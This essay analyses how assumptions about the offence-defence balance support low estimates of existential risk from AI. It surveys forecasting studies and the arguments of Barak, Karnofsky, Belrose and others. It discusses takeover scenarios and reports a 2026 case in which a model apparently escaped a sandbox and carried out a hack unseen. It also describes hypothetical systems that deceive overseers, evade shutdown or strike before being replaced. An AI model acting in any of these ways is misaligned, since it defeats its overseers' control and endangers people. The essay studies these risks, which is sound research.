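# Defence-dominance assumptions in low estimates of AI existential risk

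## Existential risk from AI and the offence-defence balance

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. People who have studied the question put the probability anywhere from well under 1 per cent to above 50 per cent. Some of those who give low estimates accept that dangerous AI systems will exist but expect better AI systems to contain them. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or survive an attack. Scholars of war call this the offence-defence balance and have argued about it since the 1970s.

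An engineered disease that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world in which AI systems ran every army and treasury and humans could never regain control. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice, and that choice affects probability estimates. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) counts extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. Someone who also counts that world will reach a higher figure from the same evidence. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years, while many forecasters mean this century. A low estimate, which here means a probability of roughly 3 per cent or less, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time span and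 outcomes it covers.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which smaller AI-caused harms weaken economic and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The concept of defence fits decisive risk much more easily, because there is an attacker to defend against.

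### Aligned and misaligned systems

An aligned system reliably does what its legitimate overseers intend, including when nobody is watching. If told to cut a hospital's drug bill, it looks for cheaper suppliers and does not alter prescriptions when no auditor is logged in. A misaligned system pursues aims its overseers did not intend and would reject. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes what appears to be an example from 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly secure sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and carried out a hack without its handlers' knowledge.

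*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines alignment as good behaviour according to another entity's values, where that entity may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system perfectly aligned with one government can therefore be an attacker from a neighbouring government's point of view.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A superintelligent system would be a better virologist, general, lawyer and programmer than the best human in each field, whereas a program that beats every chess player is superhuman at only one task. The danger may not require superintelligence, however. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could threaten humanity by sheer number.

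In a multipolar world, many actors control AI systems of comparable strength. For example, half a dozen companies in two or three countries might run roughly equal models, with none able to overrule the rest. The alternative is that one company or state is far ahead of everyone else. *Could a company overpower nations* raises the idea of deliberately keeping several AI companies at the same level of capability so that none gains the power of a state, but acknowledges that this is in tension with efforts to prevent an AI takeover. Containment by better AI usually assumes a multipolar world, because someone other than the attacker must have a system strong enough to contain the attack.

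### An idea from the study of war

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that would all prefer peace so often arm against one another. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. The severity of this dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. If holding ground is easier than taking it, defence has the advantage, and a state can make itself safer without making others much less safe.

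Statesmen have been bad at judging whether offence or defence had the advantage. Bismarck's quick victories, won with fairly light losses, persuaded European leaders that the next war would go the same way, and in 1914 the armies on both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. The next generation therefore expected another stalemate, and was wrong again when Germany invaded France. Experts with fresh data did no better. The first analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that 20,000-dollar missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a poor buy and restored the advantage of defence, but within five years Jervis reported that closer study had left the question open.

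### Three meanings of the balance

Informally, the offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. This definition covers at least three quantities, and some can favour offence while others favour defence.

The most common measure of the offence-defence balance is a ratio of costs. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, express this mathematically. A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and F(A, D) is the degree of success the attacker can expect. For a level of success that counts as winning, A* is the smallest investment that reaches it against a given D. The balance is then D / A*, and a larger number means an easier attack. If an invader needs 3 million dollars to beat a defender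 who has spent 1 million, the ratio is one third. From the defender's side, this is the required defence ratio, the units of defensive effort needed to neutralise one unit of offensive effort. A situation is defence-dominant when this ratio is below one, because defenders can then expect to prevail with no more resources than the attackers. Defenders can still win when the ratio is above one if they outspend the attackers by enough. The ratio may change as both sides spend more, which is why Garfinkel and Dafoe write it as a function of D.

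Jervis also asked, separately from cost, whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand. Most later writers have dropped this question from the definition and treat first-strike advantage as a separate concept. The question also arises for AI. The Existential Risks Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that a model which knows its developer will replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning, instead of waiting until it is sure. A misaligned system in that position would strike early even where the costs favoured the defence.

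Even a successful defence can allow serious damage before it works. The First World War is the standard illustration. Defence had an overwhelming advantage by the cost measure, and the result was deadlock and slaughter. Jervis remarks that where defence dominates, victory comes "only at enormous cost". A greater defensive advantage by the cost measure need not mean less damage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is very strong, because keeping the peace takes little arms spending. They do worst when the balance is in the middle, because deterring an attack takes heavy arms spending and the wars that still happen are large. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely but tends to make it short and small. In this model, a partial improvement in defence could therefore leave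 both states worse off.

### A vaccine as an example

The campaign group PauseAI notes in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that a virus copies itself, while people have to make a vaccine and administer it. Suppose an attacker spends 1 million dollars to release a new virus, and governments spend 10 billion to develop a vaccine and deliver it to everyone within a year. The required defence ratio is 10,000, but governments can afford 10 billion dollars. The vaccine ends the epidemic, so the defence has won, but if the virus killed one person in fifty in the meantime, about 160 million people are dead.

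The figure of 160 million deaths depends on how deadly the virus was, how fast it spread and how long the vaccine took. It cannot be worked out from the cost ratio or from who won. Halving the vaccine delay might save most of those lives without changing the cost ratio.

The balance is different in other domains. For a ground invasion, soldiers use a rule of thumb that the attacker needs three times the defender's force. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reports that in computer security the common belief is instead that attackers have the advantage, though there is no consensus. The numbers behind such beliefs can be very uncertain, since Lohn mentions cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million. Domains differed even within the same war in 1914, when the armies attacked each other while the navies stayed behind submarines,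 mines and coastal guns and prepared to be attacked.

The offence-defence balance also depends on the attacker's goal. An essay in The Course Correct imagines a mountainous country that an invader must outspend three to one to conquer half of it. Conquering all of it takes no more than equal spending, because the country's small population would be spread too thin defending everything. In the essay's other example, a country walls itself off from its neighbours, which allows one of them to use germs it had held back for fear of infecting its own people. Lohn doubts that defining a single balance for the cyber domain is feasible or even desirable. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats society as a whole as the defender and finds that the same AI system can favour attack in one area and defence in another.

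### What matters for existential risk

Of the three meanings, the damage done before the defence works determines whether a catastrophe is existential. A country can rebuild after losing a war and a company can restore lost data from a backup, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, makes this point with the example of conquered peoples, who were not helped when their conqueror's advantage later faded. A temporary advantage is enough if the attacker can use it to do something permanent. The cost ratio still matters because it helps determine how long an attack goes on and how far it gets, but a favourable long-run ratio does not rule out extinction before the defence works.

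This also supports the optimists' case. Even a poor defence can prevent extinction if it keeps some viable part of humanity alive, and past conflicts have barely reached 1 per cent of the world's population, according to the same reply to Tabarrok. The hypothetical pandemic above would be among the worst events in history but not an existential catastrophe. Defences have less room to fail when the danger is loss of control, since an attacker could in principle seize the decisive institutions and kill hardly anyone.

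States can also protect themselves through deterrence rather than defence. Jervis notes that nobody can defend against a full nuclear attack, but that the threat of retaliation produces much the same stability as a strong defence would. Deterrence requires an attacker with something to lose. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives the crude example of an AI that poisons the atmosphere. A state that did this would kill its own people too, but a machine that no longer needed human labour might be largely unaffected. Cappelen and colleagues, answering a critic, likewise doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. If they are right, containment has to rely on stopping attacks rather than deterring them.

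The Existential Risks Observatory proposes what it calls the single domain theorem: if offence wins in even one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This is almost true by definition. The difficult question is whether any single domain is sufficient, which depends on facts about biology, computer networks and weapons.

### Different reasons for a low estimate

Two people can both estimate existential risk from AI at 3 per cent for very different reasons. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive: science never manages to build extremely powerful AI; humanity bans it; the powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy us; or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of the chances that each fails, given that the earlier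 ones have failed. If each of these chances is 50 per cent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. If each is 10 per cent, the risk is one in ten thousand.

Someone who is 97 per cent sure that the science will stall, and who expects catastrophe if it does not, puts the risk at 0.03 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 3 per cent. Someone else might rule out a stall or a ban, think it 70 per cent likely that powerful systems will have harmless goals, and expect detection and disabling to work nine times in ten if they do not. That estimate is 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.1, which is also 3 per cent. A year of rapid AI progress should alarm the first person far more than the second, while evidence that hackers usually beat network defenders should alarm the second far more than the first.

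Doubts that powerful AI is coming soon are fairly common. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that one AI expert, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Others accept that very capable systems are coming but doubt that they will have aims of their own. Cappelen and colleagues cite the philosopher Gallow, who asks why an intelligent agent must have desires at all. If either doubt is correct, the risk from misaligned AI is small whether attack or defence has the advantage.

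*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the main path to disaster into the probability that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that AI takes over if it arrives (p₂), and that the AI which takes over is misaligned (p₃). People who expect the technology to stall assign a low p₁. People whose low estimates depend on the offence-defence balance can accept a p₁ close to one and grant that some powerful systems will be misaligned. They assign a low p₂ because they think aligned systems would be strong enough to stop a takeover attempt. In practice, many people hold some mixture of these views, and a published figure of 1 or 2 per cent is often given without the separate probabilities behind it.

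## Who gives low estimates, and the reasons they state

Some forecasting studies ask people to write down the reasons for their estimates. Forecasters with low estimates cite the difficulty of killing everyone far more often than defence by better AI systems. Some of the best-known people with low estimates do claim that good AI will stop bad AI, but their estimates are low mostly because they expect alignment to go well.

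### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts, of whom about 30 specialised in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

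For the extinction question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports a median of 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13 and 12 per cent.

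Doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive explain part of the superforecasters' low figure, but they still thought extinction unlikely when asked to assume it would. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and for extinction by 2200 it was 3 per cent.

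Each of the nine teams summarised its members' arguments, and at least seven argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. The true number may be higher, because Hadshar quotes examples from the summaries and does not tally them. One team pointed to the two million people living in the Sahara, and another thought that remote villagers, like raccoons, would pose too little threat for an AI to exterminate them.

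Only two teams are quoted as saying that people would fight back. One listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan as obstacles to a misaligned AI. A third team thought AI might make countermeasures to biological weapons easier, though it added that vaccines would take time to produce at scale. The idea that other AI systems would act as checks on a dangerous one comes up once. Another team warned that forecasters tend to underrate "defense", by which it meant progress in alignment research.

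The question's wording probably encouraged the argument about remote villages. If 6,000 people survive in the Sahara, the outcome does not count as extinction, even if AI systems control everything else on Earth. Their survival would not affect the answer to a question about permanent loss of control, so 0.38 per cent is not an estimate of existential catastrophe in the wider sense.

Several participants later complained of low-effort answers, which also casts doubt on the figures. One described a teammate who forecast that fewer than 100 people would ever be born in the future. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT was released. The experts' figure may be biased too. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and a reader of Hadshar's post noted that 42 per cent of the experts had attended its meetups, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

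The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the groups about equally accurate. The Institute hopes to learn from the questions that resolve in 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

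### Sceptics and worried experts in the same room

One explanation for the gap was that superforecasters had not understood the case for concern. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

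Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent during the study, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent forecasters or AI experts in general.

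The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below 1 trillion dollars a year or the population stays below one million. This definition excludes a world in which eight billion people are well fed but have no say over their future. Partly because of this definition, one worried participant lowered their forecast after coming to think that an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive.

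The sceptics expected AI to keep advancing. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 per cent, slightly above the worried group's 88 per cent. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Much of their optimism was about this century, since they put a 30 per cent chance on AI causing extinction, halving the population or making human life miserable over the next thousand years.

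When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics again stressed how hard it is to kill everyone and how many things would have to go wrong. They also expected people to solve alignment and control problems. The idea of aligned AI systems fighting misaligned ones is not in the summary of their main arguments, but it appears in an appendix. A sceptic given the alias James predicts there that people will build "AIs that search for mis-aligned AIs", and further AIs to catch any of those that go wrong. James compares the arrangement to an immune system, with humans as the killer cells. Two other sceptics in the appendix argue that humanity could defend itself, and one cites armies, intelligence agencies and companies.

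Vincent, a worried participant, took the opposite view: "Destroying the world is offense-dominant". Vincent imagined a system that was still worse than humans at many things but could copy itself and was better than them at finding unknown software flaws. Such a system could take over computers, improve itself and trick people into making a pathogen.

The sceptics' assumptions about the offence-defence balance are clearer from their answers about what would change their minds than from their stated reasons. They found questions about new lethal technologies and power-seeking AI among the most informative. Five of the seven sceptics who answered the question on lethal technologies would become more worried if such technologies advanced by 2030. Most of these sceptics had not argued that defence would win, but their estimates depended on attack staying difficult. Nine of the 11 would also become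 more worried if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The 2026 sandbox escape is similar evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts gave higher estimates for faster AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers, collected in May and June 2026, about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so large happened. The survey did not ask about extinction, and its 2 per cent does not measure the same thing as the tournament's 3 per cent.

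### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

The clearest numerical sign of a belief in containment comes from a different project. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that breaks the danger from power-seeking AI into six premises. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay Good Judgment, a forecasting company, 231,000 dollars for superforecasters to review it. Twenty-one of them first worked alone, then debated the premises with others on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) reports their medians alongside his own estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. All the premises concern events by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold.

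| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans and understands the uses of power is possible and affordable | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 58% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in very harmful ways, for instance causing over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
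| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 5% | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, but their median estimate of the total risk was lower, at 1 per cent compared with his 5 per cent. Multiplying their median answers to the individual questions gives 0.2 per cent. The two figures differ because the median of the forecasters' totals need not equal the product of their median answers.

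Most of the difference comes from the fifth premise. The superforecasters thought that even after misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, there was only a 5 per cent chance that the trouble would end in human disempowerment. Replacing their 5 per cent with Carlsmith's 40 raises the product from 0.2 to 1.7 per cent. So these forecasters seem to expect dangerous AI systems to exist and to be stopped. We can't tell from the number who they think would stop them. It could be aligned AI, soldiers, regulators or engineers with access to the power supply. Their initial answers to this premise ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

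Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, and anyone who counts every permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe should replace the 40 per cent with 100. The time horizon also matters. The same project's forecasters were asked separately about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that human-level general AI exists by 2070, and they answered 6 per cent.

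Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, was not part of the superforecaster project but reviewed Carlsmith's draft in 2021. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he argued that a power-seeking AI would appear in a world full of other advanced systems, which would give people the "firepower" to correct it. He added that human societies already contain powerful agents with bad aims. He gave the example of China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet competition still keeps it in check.

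The review gives several ways this could work with AI. Specialised cyber-defence systems would block hacking, and it should be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another. If that failed, the US Navy could intercept shipments of computer chips and missiles could destroy data centres. Aschenbrenner concluded that the chance of disaster was substantially lower than Carlsmith thought, but said the argument fails if one system suddenly leaps far ahead of all others or if many systems deceive people in the same way for years. Carlsmith replied that rivalry between AI systems is not enough, since fierce competition among humans has not made chimpanzees any freer.

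This is recognisably the defence argument, and Boaz Barak and Holden Karnofsky have made related arguments. But it comes from someone who was asked to criticise a long report premise by premise. People who publish a single figure usually say much less about defence.

### Individuals with low figures

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of doom from AI at about 1 per cent. Their main argument is that AI will be easy to align. In a later exchange with critics, Belrose said the figure excludes misuse, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a weapon, and did not give an end date for it.

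When asked about misuse and rogue systems, Belrose said that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for thousands of years, and considered this strong evidence that good AIs will be able to do the same to rogue AIs. Belrose was much less sure about the offence-defence balance itself, calling the evidence mixed, and only weakly expected defence to have the advantage, mainly because power would become more centralised.

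Critics replied by citing the conquistadors, the slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans as cases in which the stronger group did the harm. One asked what law of nature guaranteed that the pattern would continue, and Belrose replied, "Game theory". The comparison with police and criminals is weaker than it looks, because police do not usually face criminals who can copy themselves or who might kill everyone by succeeding once. Belrose and Pope's 1 per cent estimate could still hold without the comparison, because it excludes misuse and relies mainly on alignment being easy, with defence as a second line of protection.

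Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has said more bluntly that good AI will stop bad AI. He also argues that it should rarely need to. In arguments with critics in 2023, he said that AI systems would want to dominate humans only if somebody designed them to, and that engineers would obviously design them not to. If nobody found a way to make powerful systems safe, he said, the worst outcome would be that "we won't deploy them". He called a sudden leap to superintelligence "utterly impossible" and pointed to corporate law as an example of how societies already control powerful entities. LeCun gave no probability in these exchanges, although critics reasonably took his remark about deployment to imply a risk near zero.

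The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog is more specific. In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, the blogger put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked the meaning of each stage with the blogger before replying:

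1. There is a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds AI able to seize power, even in the very distant future.
2. If somebody does, there is a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training methods make it safe enough.
3. If they do not, there is a 70 per cent chance that better alignment methods succeed.
4. If those fail too, there is a 60 per cent chance that people catch AI systems doing something alarming, shut them down and ban them until alignment is solved.
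5. If that fails, there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI is simply unable to defeat humanity.

Catastrophe requires all five protections to fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. Catastrophe here means that everyone dies or humanity is otherwise radically disempowered, which is a broader outcome than the one in the Institute's studies.

The estimate depends little on winning a fight. Removing the fifth stage from the product would raise the risk only to 3.2 per cent, while removing the two alignment stages would raise it to 29 per cent. The fourth stage is a form of defence in which people notice a near miss and agree on a ban. No stage has aligned AI systems defeating misaligned ones. The blogger's doubts about stage five concern how much intelligence alone can achieve. The blogger argues that John von Neumann was perhaps the cleverest person who ever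 lived and could not have taken over the world alone.

Harms objects that multiplying stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely. The same method can also produce a high estimate of risk, since a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63 per cent risk of extinction over the century. Harms also thinks the blogger should pay more attention to the offence-defence balance, because one rogue system with a weapon able to kill all life might be enough to cause extinction even if the vast majority of systems were aligned.

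The 2.6 per cent excludes misuse, which is the risk that matters most to someone worried about engineered disease. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a further 8 per cent or so, for a total of roughly 10 per cent, which is not a low estimate by the standard used here. Belrose and Pope's figure may have a similar omission, though they have not estimated its size in the exchange.

In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith says he is "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, though he accepts that it might. He first argues against excessive caution, saying that people who feared every new technology would have remained hunter-gatherers. This is a reason to accept a risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

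The table compares these views with the three premises about defence. "Implies" means an argument depends on a premise its author does not state.

| Author | Figure | What it counts | Most powerful AI will be aligned | Aligned AI will protect people | No cheap means of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | Extinction or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Some teams expect progress on safety | One team of nine mentions AI checking AI | Implies: killing everyone stays hard |
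| Sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.12% by 2100 | Extinction or collapse lasting a million years | States that people can probably solve alignment | One participant states it | States that known weapons could not kill everyone |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | 1% by 2070 | Catastrophic loss of power to misaligned AI | Does not use: 58% for alignment being much harder | Implies containment, by unspecified means | Implies |
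| Aschenbrenner | Substantially below Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 | The same outcome | States that failures will not be strongly correlated | States | Implies |
| Belrose and Pope | About 1%, no end date given | Doom from AI, excluding misuse | States; the main reason | Belrose states it | Belrose weakly expects defence to have the advantage |
| LeCun | None given | AI domination or destruction of humanity | States | States | Implies |
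| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6%, no end date | Death or disempowerment of all humans, excluding misuse | States; the main reason | Does not use | Gives a 20% chance that AI could not defeat humanity |

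## The argument for low risk, premise by premise

The fullest statements of the defence argument come from writers who did not attach a low estimate to it. Boaz Barak gives no probability. Holden Karnofsky claims only that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is above 10 per cent, even if little more work goes into AI safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such probabilities have no sound basis. Together, however, they cover most of the premises needed for a low estimate based on defence.

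### Relative power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, not its absolute power. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A state with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is a poor pariah state. Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed, but argues that if many actors have superintelligent systems, the outcome depends on the balance between aligned and misaligned ones.

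North Korea is a better example of deterrence than of defence, because its leaders have never launched a nuclear attack that anyone had to stop. Deterrence may not work on a misaligned AI.

Barak treats intelligence as if it came in units of computing power. Attackers use some of it to do harm, defenders use some to keep people safe, and the rest goes to neutral, profit-driven work. Order holds today because societies spend more on defence, policing and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attack. Superintelligence would make each unit more effective for both attackers and defenders. It might help attackers more, and defenders would then need a larger advantage than they need now, but Barak points out that the extra help is finite.

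He also expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve as the attacker's effort increases. Small efforts achieve little, larger ones achieve much more, and then the curve flattens, so killing the last survivors is extremely hard. A technology that favours attackers rescales the effort axis without changing the curve's shape. The curve is a sketch, not fitted to data. It is also less reassuring than it looks, because a technology that made attackers a thousand times more effective would cut the effort needed for extinction a thousandfold.

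Barak doubts that attackers lack intelligence. Before Pearl Harbor, 11 September and 7 October, the defenders were the ones who could have used more of it. Attackers with better foresight might even have held back, since such attacks usually failed to advance their aims. This is somewhat reassuring about attackers who miscalculate, but not about a system that correctly calculates that it would win.

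Much of the essay is advice. Barak says a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute should always go to safety research, monitoring and countermeasures, and he does not expect markets to arrange this in time. Commercial aviation had strong incentives to become safe, but took about 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. He also says nobody yet knows how to make AI systems follow their instructions reliably when an adversary supplies part of the input. So the essay describes conditions under which humanity would be fairly safe, but leaves open how likely those conditions are.

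### Outnumbering misaligned systems

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes how the favourable balance might come about. Training on huge amounts of human writing might give the first AI systems of roughly human ability a good grasp of what their supervisors want, and a little further training might be enough to make them do it. If alignment at this level is that easy, companies could soon be running far more aligned systems than misaligned ones.

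More advanced and less safe systems could still follow, and careless or malicious people could build their own. Karnofsky suggests three developments that might keep misaligned systems rare:

- Researchers, with AI help, find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems improve.
- Somebody demonstrates the danger so convincingly that governments impose standards and monitoring.
- AI becomes so good at finding and repairing security holes that people can contain even extremely capable systems.

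People and aligned systems could then use their greater numbers to push for stricter standards and monitoring, which would make misaligned systems even rarer.

Karnofsky concedes that a heavily outnumbered group of misaligned systems might still cause an existential catastrophe. The researcher Steve Byrnes had argued that this could happen if there are fairly simple ways to cause mass destruction that only drastic measures could prevent. Karnofsky replies that there is little historical evidence of such methods. Capable people who want to cause widespread destruction, even at the cost of their own lives, appear from time to time, but so far none has managed anything on that scale alone. A small number of human survivors, backed by aligned systems, might also be enough to defeat the attackers, and a misaligned system that expects to lose has less reason to attack.

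He considers three objections to the argument as a whole: AI could outgrow its supervisors too quickly, human-level ability could be hard to produce without dangerous ambitions, and attack could be so easy that greater numbers don't help. He gives each less than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Even so, if each had a 40 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 78 per cent.

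Two details of the scenario also matter for a low estimate based on it. When Karnofsky wrote, the most capable models had been trained with very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. He thought this made alignment easier but expected it to change, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning. He also thought rapid progress was more likely to make each system much more capable than just to increase the number of systems with human-level ability. Ten thousand aligned systems might then be no match for one much stronger misaligned system, so the number of systems on each side is a poor measure of strength.

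### Defence by ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the main defences against AI should lie outside the model. Their argument does not rely on aligned superintelligence. For example, someone who wants to steal passwords may ask a model to write a persuasive email. The model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud here, because the information that makes the email harmful is in the attacker's own program. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

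Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to work against misaligned AI. Banks already have financial controls, and dangerous industries have safety rules. Organisations also test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not be put in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem in which the defender has advantages, including the ability to examine the system's internals.

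Unlike Barak's and Karnofsky's arguments, this version can survive if most powerful systems turn out to be misaligned, because filters, locks and auditors would still be there. But it requires people to remain in control of important decisions and AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, rejects the idea that control without alignment is sufficient. The Princeton essay also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission for anyone estimating the chance of a violent takeover.

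Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements resolved the question. On this view, someone who says 2 per cent for AI is expressing uncertainty about whether the risk is real. The essay therefore does not support any particular low figure.

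*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the same authors, says explicitly that their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly, but attackers don't have to wait for companies to reorganise their work. They accept that AI could upset the balance in computer security, as the first internet worms did when 15-year-olds could take down leading websites, and that this would put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They recommend public investment in defence and complain that the US government has so far invested little.

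### The five premises

The strongest version combines Barak's division of compute with Karnofsky's account of how aligned systems come to be in the majority:

1. Most powerful AI systems, weighted by the compute they use, are aligned.
2. Enough of the aligned systems work on defence.
3. The defenders' advantage over the attackers exceeds the required defence ratio.
4. No cheap technology makes that ratio unreachable.
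5. An existential catastrophe from AI can come about only through an attack.

If all five premises are true, dangerous AI systems may exist and do great harm, but they will not destroy humanity or take permanent control of its future.

People who say that good AI will stop bad AI usually state the premise that most systems will be aligned and leave the others implicit. They seldom say how much of the aligned compute will go to defence. Barak does, but as a recommendation. Karnofsky says that aligned systems would use their greater numbers against misaligned ones, but doesn't say who would pay for this or order it.

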